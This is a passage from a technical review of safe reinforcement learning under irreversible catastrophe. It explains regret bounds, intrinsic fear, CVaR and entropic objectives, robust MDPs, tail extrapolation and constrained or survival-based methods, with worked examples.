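Under most guarantees, regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, which theorists call *sublinear* regret. If regret grows as √T over T steps, a learner can lose 100 units over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step. Over a million steps it can lose 1,000 units, or 0.001 per step. The average approaches zero while the total keeps growing. A loss of 1,000 units is within this limit whether it comes from a thousand small errors or from one accident.

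Average regret per step is a sensible measure when losses are recoverable, but it is close to useless for catastrophes, because small risks add up over a long run, as they did for the cutting machine. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* regret to approach zero as the horizon T grows. Over a million steps, the total might be 0.001, whereas a √T limit allows an average of 0.001 for each step.

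This requirement can be met even though regret against an optimal policy can only accumulate during a run, because it compares runs of different lengths. A learner designed for a million decisions has to be more careful from the first one than a learner designed for a thousand. Multiplying the chances of survival instead of adding up rewards is not enough to meet the requirement. Plaut and colleagues mention earlier work on the geometric mean of payoffs, whose guarantees only make the average chance of catastrophe approach zero.

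Trial and error alone cannot make total regret vanish, even in harmless environments. Liu and Su prove that for every learner there is some MDP in which its expected regret, by their lenient measure, is at least √(SAT)/(20√2) once T exceeds SA. With 10 states and 2 actions, this bound is about 158 units over a million steps. To tell apart two actions whose rewards differ by 0.01, a learner needs on the order of 10,000 trials, and many of those go to the worse action. The learner therefore needs another source of information, and Plaut and colleagues use a mentor.

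### Heaven or Hell

If nothing limits the damage a mistake can do, no learner can guarantee even sublinear regret. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) takes the standard example from a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter, and Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner must choose between two actions, α and β. In one possible world, α leads to a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and β leads to a reward of 0. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. The learner cannot tell which world it is in before it chooses, and it cannot undo the choice afterward.

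Suppose the learner chooses α with probability q. Over T steps, its expected regret is (1 − q)T in the world where α is good and qT in the other. Whatever q is, one of these is at least T/2, so no algorithm can guarantee less in both worlds. Adding a third action, "wait for a reward of 0", does not help, because the best policy earns T in either world and a learner that waits for ever has a regret of T in both.

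A learner could start with probabilities for the two worlds and maximise its expected reward, but the result depends on those probabilities. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a "dogmatic" prior, a set of very pessimistic starting beliefs under which a learner never departs from a given policy as long as that policy yields enough reward. In a task that gives one point for each correctly predicted bit, such a learner could go on getting a third of the bits right without ever discovering that coin tosses would get half.

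The best defence of the standard assumptions is that a guarantee for a whole class of environments requires either excluding Heaven or Hell from the class or giving the learner something besides its own trials. The 2016 work formulates a fairly general condition, *recoverability*. If a learner follows the worst possible policy up to time t and then switches to the best one, its remaining loss, compared with having followed the best policy throughout, must shrink to zero as t grows. Under this condition, and some conditions on discounting, a learner that becomes optimal in the long run also has sublinear regret. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their own work also faces the problem. They assume a mentor, while Liaw and Plaut assume that the learner can always safely abstain.

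Cohen, Catt and Hutter accept part of this defence in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). They study agents that must eventually act optimally in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because the best rewards may require a sequence of actions it has neglected. Suppose the agent keeps getting chances to destroy itself, and each attempt succeeds with probability at least ε. The chance of surviving n attempts is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated, which is Cohen and colleagues' term for ending up where such chances no longer arise. Their proof assumes only that the true environment does not offer near-maximal rewards for ever.

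They conclude that the prospects when mistakes can't be repaired are bleak enough to justify, in one sense, the usual assumption that they can. But they also compare it with the common assumption that measurement noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that relies on the bell curve often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape, while one that relies on every mistake being repairable may fail completely when that is false.

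The comparison is persuasive, but the theorem is less alarming for ordinary engineering. An engineer who knows what kind of machine the controller will run does not need optimality in every computable environment, and can rule out many dangerous experiments in advance. The standard guarantees remain useful for a web page or a simulator, where somebody can restore the previous state, but they do not protect a controller whose machine cannot be replaced.

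### Failures that the learner rarely sees, or forgets

Practical learners have two further difficulties, whichever theorem is used. Training data usually contain few or no examples of rare failures, just as the delivery robot had a fair chance of completing 100 direct trips without incident. And as a policy improves, it visits dangerous states less often, so the data contain fewer examples of what makes those states dangerous.

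A learner that keeps a separate table entry for each state and action remembers what it learned about a cliff even if it never returns there. A *deep Q-network* (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network, may forget it. Each update changes the whole network a little to fit recent experience, typically drawn from a store of past steps called a replay buffer. If the buffer holds the last 100,000 steps and the policy has avoided the cliff for longer than that, the buffer contains no falls. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, argue that a large penalty for falling does not solve this, because the penalty disappears from the buffer along with the fall. Keeping every past step only delays the problem, because the share of the data that shows falls shrinks toward zero.

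The effect appears in a small game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 to the left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward equals the position, so it increases as the player climbs, but a player who goes past either end falls off. A good policy is to go right below some threshold and left above it. The DQN learned a good policy quickly, but with more training it collapsed into always moving right, and the player fell again. In Cart-Pole, a pole-balancing task, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures per turn.

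Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy called *intrinsic fear*, which adds a second neural network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm puts the k states before it into a "danger" buffer, and it puts states from safer stretches into another. The second network trains on equal numbers from both. Because catastrophes are rare, the algorithm can keep all the dangerous examples. During training, it subtracts λ times the estimated probability from the value that the DQN learns for a move, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

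With k = 5 and λ = 40, every network with intrinsic fear stopped falling in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs. An ordinary DQN did not improve when it was shown its past catastrophes more often. In Cart-Pole, a warning distance of five steps gave mixed results because it was often too late by then to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues increased the distance to 20.

Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games and labelled every lost life a catastrophe, although the player has three lives and can start again. In Asteroids, the DQN with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives than the ordinary DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the one with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Seaquest, the score rose but the rate of lost lives stayed about the same. They suggest that the learner may have found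 a way to trade lives for points, which a penalty of limited size always permits.

The penalty can also make a policy too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, a perfectly accurate fear network lowers average reward by at most λε, on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ = 40 and ε = 1%, the bound is 0.4. A policy that must operate close to danger, such as one that runs a cutting machine near its top speed, could lose much of its reward.

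A fear network also needs catastrophes to learn from. It can collect as many as it needs in a game, but in a factory the first example would be a wrecked machine. The network could then help protect the factory's other machines, provided they fail in similar ways.

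## Does optimising for the worst outcomes prevent catastrophes?

Intrinsic fear keeps the ordinary objective and subtracts a penalty near danger. Other methods change the objective so that bad outcomes get more weight than their probability alone would give them. These methods can work well when losses vary in size, but they help much less against a single failure that either happens or doesn't.

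### Giving bad outcomes more weight

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. With 1,000 runs, the average of the 50 largest total losses estimates CVaR for the worst 5%. If outcomes are measured as rewards, the estimate is the average of the 50 lowest returns.

A single direct trip earns the delivery robot 90 points with probability 99%, and nothing if someone destroys it. The safe route earns 80. The worst 5% of direct trips are the 1% that end in destruction and another 4% that earn 90, so they average 0.8 × 90 = 72. A planner that maximises the average over the worst 5% of trips therefore takes the safe route, even if it ignores the robot's future earnings.

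*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) uses an equivalent definition of CVaR, in which an imaginary opponent changes the probabilities of the outcomes to make the average as bad as possible, but cannot multiply any probability by more than 1/0.05 = 20. For the robot, the opponent raises the risk of destruction from 1% to 20%, which again gives 72 points. The limit of 20 applies however terrible the outcome is, so it restricts how much caution CVaR can add. If the true risk is below about 0.56%, CVaR favours the direct route, because even 20 times that risk does not outweigh the ten points the route gains.

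The *entropic* objective has no such limit. For a random loss X, it is

(1/β) ln E[exp(βX)],

where E is the expected value and β > 0 sets the degree of caution. Minimising it is the same as maximising expected utility with an exponential utility function. As β approaches zero, it becomes the ordinary expected loss. With a larger β, each additional unit of loss counts for more than the one before.

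The table compares the objectives for a run that loses 1,000 points with probability one in 10,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Each figure is the certain loss that would be equally bad under that objective.

| Objective | Equivalent certain loss |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 100 |
| Entropic, β = 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | 116 |
| Entropic, β = 0.05 | 816 |

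The entropic figures depend heavily on β, which designers must choose to suit the units of the reward. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that the entropic measure, unlike CVaR, is not *coherent*. One requirement of coherence is that doubling every loss doubles the measured risk. Doubling the loss from the failure from 1,000 to 2,000 points raises CVaR for the worst 5% from 2 to 4, but it raises the entropic figure for β = 0.01 from 116 to 1,079.

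According to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), engineers in process control often prefer to penalise variance because the penalty has one parameter and matches their idea of process variability. But the penalty also applies to unusually good runs.

### Planning for the worst model

In a *robust MDP*, the designer accounts for uncertainty about the model by specifying a set of possible models. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines the planner's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return under the worst model in the set. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes such a planner as risk neutral but ambiguity averse. It guards against uncertainty about which model is true, but still maximises the average return within the worst model.

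A robust planner helps when past data contain no failures. A record of 100 direct trips without incident is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any risk up to about 3%, even though the observed failure rate is zero. A robust planner that allows for a 3% risk values a direct trip at 87.3 points. It takes the direct route only if the robot's average working life is below about four trips, compared with 12 trips for a planner that uses the true risk of 1%.

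The planner finds such a policy by working backwards from the end of the run. In each state, it assumes the least favourable probabilities in the set for each action, then picks the best action. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) notes that the problem remains tractable if the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. For general sets, finding the worst case of even one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Assuming independence can make the planner more cautious than the designer intended. For instance, a robot that crosses ten streets plans as though all ten were at their most dangerous at once.

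### Training on the other objectives

The entropic objective also allows planning backwards. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) gives the recursion, which it credits to Howard and Matheson's work of 1972. Written for losses, the value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = (1/β) ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(β[loss + V(s′)]),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and V(s′) is the value of the best action there. This is the ordinary planning equation with an exponential average in place of the plain one. A policy that is optimal at the start is then also optimal for every later part of the problem, which *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) says is not generally true of other risk measures.

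Discounting makes the best policy less cautious as the run goes on. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of its size, which has the same effect as reducing β to 0.37 of its value. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik show in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) that without discounting, a single unchanging policy can be optimal, provided the process is sure to end eventually.

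CVaR has no equally simple recursion. A common approach is to run the current policy many times, average the worst results, adjust the policy's parameters to improve that average, and repeat.

Another approach is to learn the whole distribution of returns. Ordinary Q-learning stores only the expected return for each state and action. *Softmax gradient policy for variance minimization and risk-averse multi armed bandits* (Turinici, 2026) reviews several methods that learn the distribution. C51 learns a probability for each return in a fixed list. QR-DQN learns a set of quantiles, such as the return that 10% of runs fall below, and IQN learns a function that gives any quantile. After each step, the learner adds the reward to the discounted distribution for the next state and moves its stored distribution towards the result. It can then estimate the CVaR of an action by averaging the lowest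 quantiles.

The stored distribution may still be too coarse to capture rare failures. If a network stores 200 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is the return that 0.25% of runs fall below. A failure that occurs in one run in 10,000 is much rarer than that, so it has almost no effect on any stored value.

### Why CVaR needs a memory

Suppose a factory wants to maximise its average output on the worst half of its days. In the morning, a machine makes 0 or 60 parts with equal probability. In the afternoon, the controller can run it slow and make 40 parts for certain, or run it fast and make 0 or 100 with equal probability. The morning's output does not affect the machine's condition.

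The worst half of days average 40 parts if the controller always runs slow in the afternoon, and 30 if it always runs fast. The best plan is to run fast after a bad morning and slow after a good one, which raises that average to 50. The controller can't follow this plan if it only knows the machine's condition, because it also needs to know how the morning went.

The plan also conflicts with what a controller would choose if it recalculated CVaR at midday for the afternoon alone. After a bad morning, the worst half of fast afternoons produce nothing, so the controller would run slow. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives the formal condition, called *time consistency*. If two plans give the same result now and the first is at least as good from the next step on, the first must be at least as good overall. CVaR of a whole run violates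 this condition, because running slow is at least as good after either morning by the midday calculation, but always running slow is worse than the plan over the whole day.

The best plan gambles after a bad morning because such a day can already count among the worst half, and CVaR takes a plain average within that half. Chen's planner took similar gambles near ruin, but this example involves no catastrophe.

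Researchers have extended the state in two ways. In the first, the controller tracks the running total, but the planner then has to compute a value for every possible total, and the totals may have no upper limit. In the second, the controller tracks a risk level between 0 and 1. In the factory, the level starts at 0.5, rises to 1 after a bad morning and falls to 0 after a good one. The controller finds the best plan by maximising the plain average at level 1 and the worst case at level 0.

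In 2015, Chow and colleagues built a planning algorithm based on risk levels, which many later methods adopted. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that it can fail. In a small counterexample, the algorithm estimates a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR is 0, and such errors can be arbitrarily large. Godbout and Durand prove that the algorithm's estimate is never too low, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also show that a single policy of this kind cannot always be optimal for every starting risk level. In the counterexample, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with the same risk level, but each requires a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each starting risk level.

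An alternative is to apply the risk measure again at every step. This restores time consistency, but the resulting number can be hard to interpret (Delage, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*). In the factory, this approach leads to running slow every afternoon, so the worst half of days average 40 parts instead of 50. In *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025), learners trained on whole-run risk measures did better than both learners that maximise expected return and learners that apply a risk measure at each step. Policies that choose actions partly at random tended to do worse on risk because they added their own randomness to the environment's.

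### Failures missing from the sample

A failure with probability one in 10,000 makes up only 1/500 of the worst 5% of runs, and ordinary bad runs make up the rest. If the failure loses 1,000 points, a change that doubles its probability but saves three points on each ordinary bad run will improve the CVaR, which is the average loss over that worst 5%. A learner that minimises this CVaR would therefore adopt the change.

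Averaging over only the worst 0.01% of outcomes would give the failure full weight, but only if the learner has seen it. The chance that 1,000 simulated runs contain no such failure is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. In that case, any objective computed from those runs alone, however cautious, will treat the risk as zero. If the sample contains one failure, the estimates are far too high. CVaR for the worst 5% comes out at 20 instead of 2, and the entropic figure for β = 0.01 at 314 instead of 116. It takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

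*Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) recommends the entropic measure for high-stakes decisions where rare events can cause extreme losses, but small samples tend to lack those events. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) analyses the estimation error for both the entropic measure and CVaR. For CVaR, a constant in the error analysis grows with the inverse square of the tail fraction, so going from the worst 5% to the worst 0.1% makes it 2,500 times larger. The constants for the entropic measure also grow without limit as the objective becomes more cautious.

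### Extrapolating from large losses

Davar and colleagues try to compensate for the shortage of extreme losses with a four-step method for learning from losses that are merely large.

The algorithm first picks a threshold u and records how far each larger loss exceeds it. A threshold that is too low includes ordinary losses, which provide little information about extreme ones, while one that is too high leaves few excesses to fit. The algorithm tests 20 thresholds between the 79th and 98th percentiles of the losses. If none gives a good fit, it uses the plain average of the worst runs instead.

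The second step is to fit a *generalised Pareto distribution* to the excesses. In this distribution, the probability that an excess is larger than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ stretches the distribution, and the shape ξ determines how quickly very large losses become rare. A theorem from the 1970s shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the distribution of the excesses approaches this form as the threshold rises.

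The third step is to extrapolate. If s is the share of losses above the threshold divided by the target tail fraction, the estimate is

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ].

Suppose the threshold is 10, the scale is 2, and 5% of losses exceed the threshold. For a target level of 99.9%, meaning the worst 0.1%, s is 0.05/0.001 = 50. The answer then depends on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Estimated CVaR, worst 0.1% |
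|---|---|
| 0 (limiting case) | 19.8 |
| 0.25 | 30.4 |
| 0.4 | 44.8 |
| 0.8 | 293 |
| 1 or more | infinite |

The shape ξ is hard to estimate. With maximum-likelihood fitting, its standard error is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses. If 1,000 runs produce 50 excesses and the true shape is 0.25, the standard error is about 0.18. An estimate of 0.4 would be within one standard error of the true shape, but it would raise the CVaR by almost half. Even with 10,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.06.

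The last step is to calculate how the estimate changes with the policy's parameters. Davar and colleagues change each parameter slightly, simulate again with the same random numbers and compare the two estimates. This requires an extra set of simulations for every parameter, which is impractical for a neural network with thousands of them. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, hold the threshold fixed and differentiate the formula directly, which gives the effect of every parameter in one calculation.

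For their financial experiments, both teams estimate the shape from the mean m and variance v of the excesses, as ½(1 − m²/v). This assumes the true shape is below 0.5, because otherwise the variance is infinite. The formula always gives a value below 0.5, so it underestimates the risk from the heaviest tails. With a true shape of 0.8 in the example above, it would put the CVaR at about 141 even with unlimited data, less than half the true value of 293.

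### What the experiments found

Davar and colleagues first used artificial losses drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution, with shapes of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The policy was a single number that set the scale of the losses. Each learning step used 2,000 simulated losses and a target level of 99.8%, so the plain average relied on only four of them. In 50 training runs, the extrapolating method approached the best policy faster, and its advantage was greater for heavier tails. The test was idealised because the losses had exactly the form of tail that the method assumes.

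Davar and colleagues then returned to the firm that has sold an option. The policy was again a single number, the share of one of the option's risks that the firm offsets by buying other options. A search with a million simulated price paths put the best share at about 0.60. They trained 100 policies with 1,000 paths per step and 100 with 10,000. Extrapolation gave smaller errors than the plain estimate in both cases. The gap was larger with 1,000 paths, where the plain estimate of the worst 0.1% rests on a single path. Neither method settled on the true best share, because both estimates are biased in samples of this size.

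Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained two neural networks on a similar task. The share price starts at 100, the option pays out only if the price ends above 140, and rare upward jumps make large payouts possible. Each network adjusts the firm's shareholding on each of 63 days. One network learned from the plain CVaR of the worst 0.1% and the other from the extrapolated CVaR.

| Shortfall | Plain CVaR | Extrapolated CVaR |
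|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths: mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths: 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary paths: largest | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| Extreme paths: mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths: 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths: largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The ordinary test used 100,000 paths. In the extreme test, which used 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the largest option payouts, extrapolation reduced the average shortfall by 43%. The advantage persisted with training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths, and neither method clearly improved with more data.

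Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the result of the extreme test should not be read as an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison over four training runs, extrapolation reduced the CVaR faster at first, but the two methods were level after about 20 passes through the data. The two tests are hard to reconcile. About 100 of the ordinary paths should belong to the extreme group, and the plain-CVaR network should have a shortfall above 49.22 on about five of those. Yet the largest shortfall in the whole ordinary sample was 50.09, which chance could explain, but not easily.

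Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit the same distribution to the costs of simulated robots that must avoid obstacles or keep to a speed limit. They use it to keep an upper quantile of the total cost per run, rather than the average, below 25. Over six training runs per method, their learner stayed within the limit after first reaching it, and earned about as much reward as a standard method that limits only the average. They report that 20 samples were enough for the fit, but with 20 excesses the standard error of the shape parameter would be around 0.3, so the policy can evidently be good even when the tail estimate is poor. They also report that the fit can be poor when extreme costs differ only slightly from normal ones.

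### A range of losses or a single event

Extrapolation works for the option because an extreme price jump causes the same kind of loss as a moderate one, but larger. A policy that handles moderate jumps better will often handle extreme ones better too. Tail objectives suit such losses well, and designers can also use extrapolation to test a finished policy.

A machine's destruction may be unrelated to its everyday losses. Suppose that losses from scrap and delays follow the fitted distribution above with a shape of 0.25, and that a hidden crack can also destroy the machine, causing a loss of 1,000. The fitted distribution puts the chance of a loss above 1,000 at about one in five billion. If the chance of a crack is one in 10,000, that estimate is too low by a factor of about 500,000, and more data on scrap and delays would not correct it.

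Even when the designers know the probability, CVaR adds little for a single event. Suppose the event costs L, happens during the run with probability P, and is the only loss. For the worst fraction a of runs, the CVaR is then

L × min(P/a, 1).

If P is below a, the CVaR is the expected loss divided by a. For the worst 5%, the designers could get the same result by making the penalty 20 times larger, and they would face the same difficulty in choosing its size. If P is above a, every run in the tail ends in failure, and reducing P doesn't change the CVaR until P falls below a. The cutting machine with an hourly risk of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of destruction over 10,000 hours. A policy that reduced this chance to 10% would have the same CVaR for the worst 5%. If the loss included missed production, the learner would have some reason to delay failure, but still little reason to make it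 less common.

Applying CVaR at every step avoids this plateau but can be extremely cautious. For the same machine, it effectively multiplies the hourly risk by 20, to one in 500. The planner then acts as though the chance of surviving 10,000 hours were about one in 500 million.

None of these objectives makes the learning itself safe either. In *A General Framework for Bandit Problems Beyond Cumulative Objectives*, Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi give the example of a drug trial in which the drug with the best average result also kills some patients. They suggest CVaR may be appropriate for controlling the fatality rate. But their algorithm uses optimistic estimates for options it has rarely tried, so it learns that a drug is dangerous by giving it to patients.

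A robust planner can guard against a single event it has never observed if the designers include that event in the set of models. For example, they need to know that a crack can destroy the machine and to put an upper limit on how likely that is. If every model leaves out the crack, planning for the worst of them gives no protection against it.

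## What does a limit on the probability of failure achieve?

Tail objectives can give a learner little incentive to make a single destructive event less likely. Designers can instead limit the probability of that event and let the learner maximise reward within the limit. The amount of protection depends on whether the limit covers one episode or the system's whole working life, and on whether the learner stays within it.

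### Limits on expected cost

A *constrained MDP* has a reward and a separate cost. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

expected total cost ≤ d,

where the designers choose d. The cost could be fuel used or time spent in a dangerous area. If a failure costs 1 and nothing else costs anything, the expected cost is the probability of failure, so d = 0.01 allows a failure in 1% of episodes.

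As with the delivery robot's direct trips, a 1% risk per episode leaves only a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000 episodes without a failure. For a 99% chance, the limit would have to be about one in 100,000 per episode.

When costs vary in size, a limit on their average does not restrict the worst ones. An average of 25 could mean a cost of 25 in every episode, or 2,500 in one episode out of 100 and nothing in the rest. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) warn in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that an optimal policy may mix rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent excessive caution. The delivery robot would do something similar if its designers allowed a 0.5% risk of destruction per trip. Considering each trip on its own, its best policy would be to toss a coin and take the direct route half the time, for an average of 84.6 points.

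### Why learners break the limit

The usual way to train such a policy is with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. The learner maximises reward minus λ times cost. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm sets

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (average cost − d)).

The multiplier, which sets the penalty for failure, rises while the learner's probability of failure is above the limit and falls while it is below. The designers choose the limit, and the algorithm searches for the penalty they would otherwise have to guess.

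For the delivery robot, the search should end near 910 points, the penalty at which the two routes are equally good. Suppose λ starts at zero, the step size is 10,000 and the robot makes 1,000 trips between updates. While the robot takes the direct route, λ rises by 10,000 × (0.01 − 0.005) = 50 at each update. λ passes 910 at the 19th update, by which time the company has lost about 190 robots. The robot then switches to the safe route, λ falls back to 900, and the robot goes direct again. From then on it alternates between the routes, so its average risk meets the limit, but every second batch of 1,000 trips has twice the permitted risk.

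Smaller steps reduce these swings but lengthen the initial climb. Some methods damp the swings with a feedback controller. A small batch of direct trips may also contain no losses by chance, and λ then falls even though the risk is too high. The multiplier responds to failures that have already happened, so preventing the first one requires a check before the action.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires replaced the limit on average cost with a limit on average *excess*, the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds a budget. Episodes under budget then cannot offset episodes over it. They compared the two limits in a simulation where a car drives to goals among hazards, with a budget of 25 per episode.

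| Limit during training | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| On excess cost | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| On excess cost, trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Limiting the excess cut the share of episodes over budget by about three quarters and reduced the reward by only 2%. The car can carry on after an overrun, so these overruns are not catastrophes. If they were, a policy that overran in 9.4% of episodes would have a 37% chance of getting through ten episodes without a catastrophe.

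### Limiting the risk of a whole run

Brázdil and colleagues' planner, RAlph, searches for the highest expected payoff while keeping the probability of ever reaching a failure state during the run at or below a limit Δ. With a limit of 1% over 1,000 trips, the delivery robot could take the direct route only once. It would do best to take it on the last trip, when it has no later earnings to lose.

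Before each move, RAlph simulates a tree of possible futures. Where a branch stops, a predictor trained on earlier episodes estimates the remaining payoff and risk. RAlph then solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find the action probabilities that give the highest estimated payoff within the limit. It draws an action from these probabilities, observes the result and updates the limit.

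The update is needed because each gamble uses up part of the allowance. If an action fails at once with probability p and the later risk is r, the total risk is p + (1 − p)r. After surviving the action, the planner can therefore accept a later risk of at most

(Δ − p)/(1 − p).

In the paper's small example, where the risky action fails half the time, a limit of 60% lets the planner take that action once. If it survives, the limit for the rest of the run falls to 20%, so the planner can take the risky action again with a probability of at most 40%.

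Brázdil and colleagues tested RAlph in mazes where a robot collects gold and each trap has a small chance of destroying it. They compared it with RAMCP, an earlier planner that has no learned predictor. In a maze with 1,136 states and a 10% limit on the probability of failure, RAMCP lost the robot in 65% of 1,000 episodes and RAlph in 0.1%. RAMCP still lost it in 41% when it could run five times as many simulations per move. In a maze with 6.6 million states and the same limit, RAlph earned 1,311 points on average and lost the robot in 6.2% of episodes. With a limit of zero, it lost no robots and earned 1,270 points, only about 3% less.

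These results come without a formal guarantee, because the predictor can be wrong. If no plan in the tree meets the limit, RAlph replaces the limit with the lowest risk it can find. During training, it may also treat its risk estimates as too pessimistic in such a case and explore without regard to the limit, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real machine. Methods that solve the linear program over every state can guarantee that the limit is met, but they scale badly. The largest test problem in the work that Brázdil and colleagues cite had 752 states.

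### Making failure cut off future reward

Other methods build survival into the return. In Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, each step has a continuation probability α, which falls when the system violates an operating limit. The learner replaces the reward r with αr and the discount factor γ with γα, so a violation reduces the current reward and all later ones. In the experiments,

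α = exp(−k × size of violation).

With k = 0.2, a violation of size 1 gives α = 0.82 and removes 18% of future reward. An ordinary penalty subtracts the same amount whenever the violation occurs, but this one subtracts more when the learner has more reward ahead. The delivery robot's risk of destruction worked the same way.

The designers can also require a minimum probability of surviving until a random time, with earlier times more likely. The Lagrange multiplier then becomes a constant bonus for every step survived. The theory assumes that rewards are never negative, since a learner that expected negative rewards would gain by failing sooner. "Survival" here means avoiding what the model counts as a violation, which need not damage anything or end the simulation.

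Milosevic and colleagues trained three simulated human bodies, with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, to walk with little effort. The operating limits covered walking speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force on the ground. The baseline, EWA, instead adjusts the penalty for effort during training. They measured success by the share of the gait cycle within the normal range of human movement, which neither method optimises directly. The survival method scored 75.9%, 70.1% and 62.9% on the three bodies, against 75.8%, 69.3% and 64.6% for EWA. Its training was steadier, and on the 90-muscle body it reached its best result after 21 million steps, against 90 million for EWA. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

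The method can fail to control total cost because the exponential flattens. With k = 0.2, a violation of size 50 already removes more than 99.99% of the future, so the learner has almost no more reason to avoid one of size 500. Milosevic and colleagues prove that total cost can grow without bound while the survival probability stays the same. In CarButton, a driving task with a cost limit of 25, one version of their method either broke the limit or lost most of its reward. In another task, PointGoal, neither version met the limit after a million steps, but one did after three million, with an average cost of 23.3 ± 11.4. They state that their method discourages dangerous actions without prohibiting them.

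*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses even less information, only a single bit that records whether a step ended in failure. It starts from contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns to reach goals by treating the places it later visited as if they had been its goals. If a run ends in a fall, the standard method uses only the places visited before the fall, but gives them the same total weight as those from a long run. An action that takes the robot to its goal just before it falls can therefore be rated as highly as one that lets it stay there.

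The correction estimates the *survival mass*, the probability that a randomly drawn future time comes before failure. If failure is L steps away, this is 1 − γ^L. With γ = 0.99, it is about 10% for 10 steps and 99% for 500. A small network learns to predict the survival mass from yes-or-no labels, and the algorithm adds the logarithm of that prediction to each action's score. This lowers the score by about 2.3 for an action followed by a fall after 10 steps, and by almost nothing for one followed by 500 safe steps.

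Li and colleagues compared the corrected method, Safe-CRL, with the uncorrected one, Scaling-CRL, on 12 navigation and walking tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. With Safe-CRL, average survival time and time spent at the goal rose in all 12 tasks. A four-legged robot spent 684 steps at its goal instead of 277, and a humanoid that had to avoid pitfalls spent 474 instead of 8. In five tasks, however, the robot reached the goal in a smaller share of episodes. In a separate test with smaller networks, a humanoid survived for an average of 413 steps instead of 114, so at most 41% of its episodes can have lasted the full 1,000 steps. Like intrinsic fear, Safe-CRL needs failures to learn from.

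### Budgets that can run out

In a *survival bandit*, the learner starts with a budget that grows with wins and shrinks with losses, and the game ends when nothing is left. *Open Problem* (Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues, 2019) defined the task and asked what an optimal strategy would look like. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) gives an answer for games in which each round changes the budget B by at most 1. For an investor, B is the starting capital. In a drug trial, an ethics committee might choose B as the total harm at which to stop. Stopping then protects later patients but doesn't undo the harm to earlier ones.

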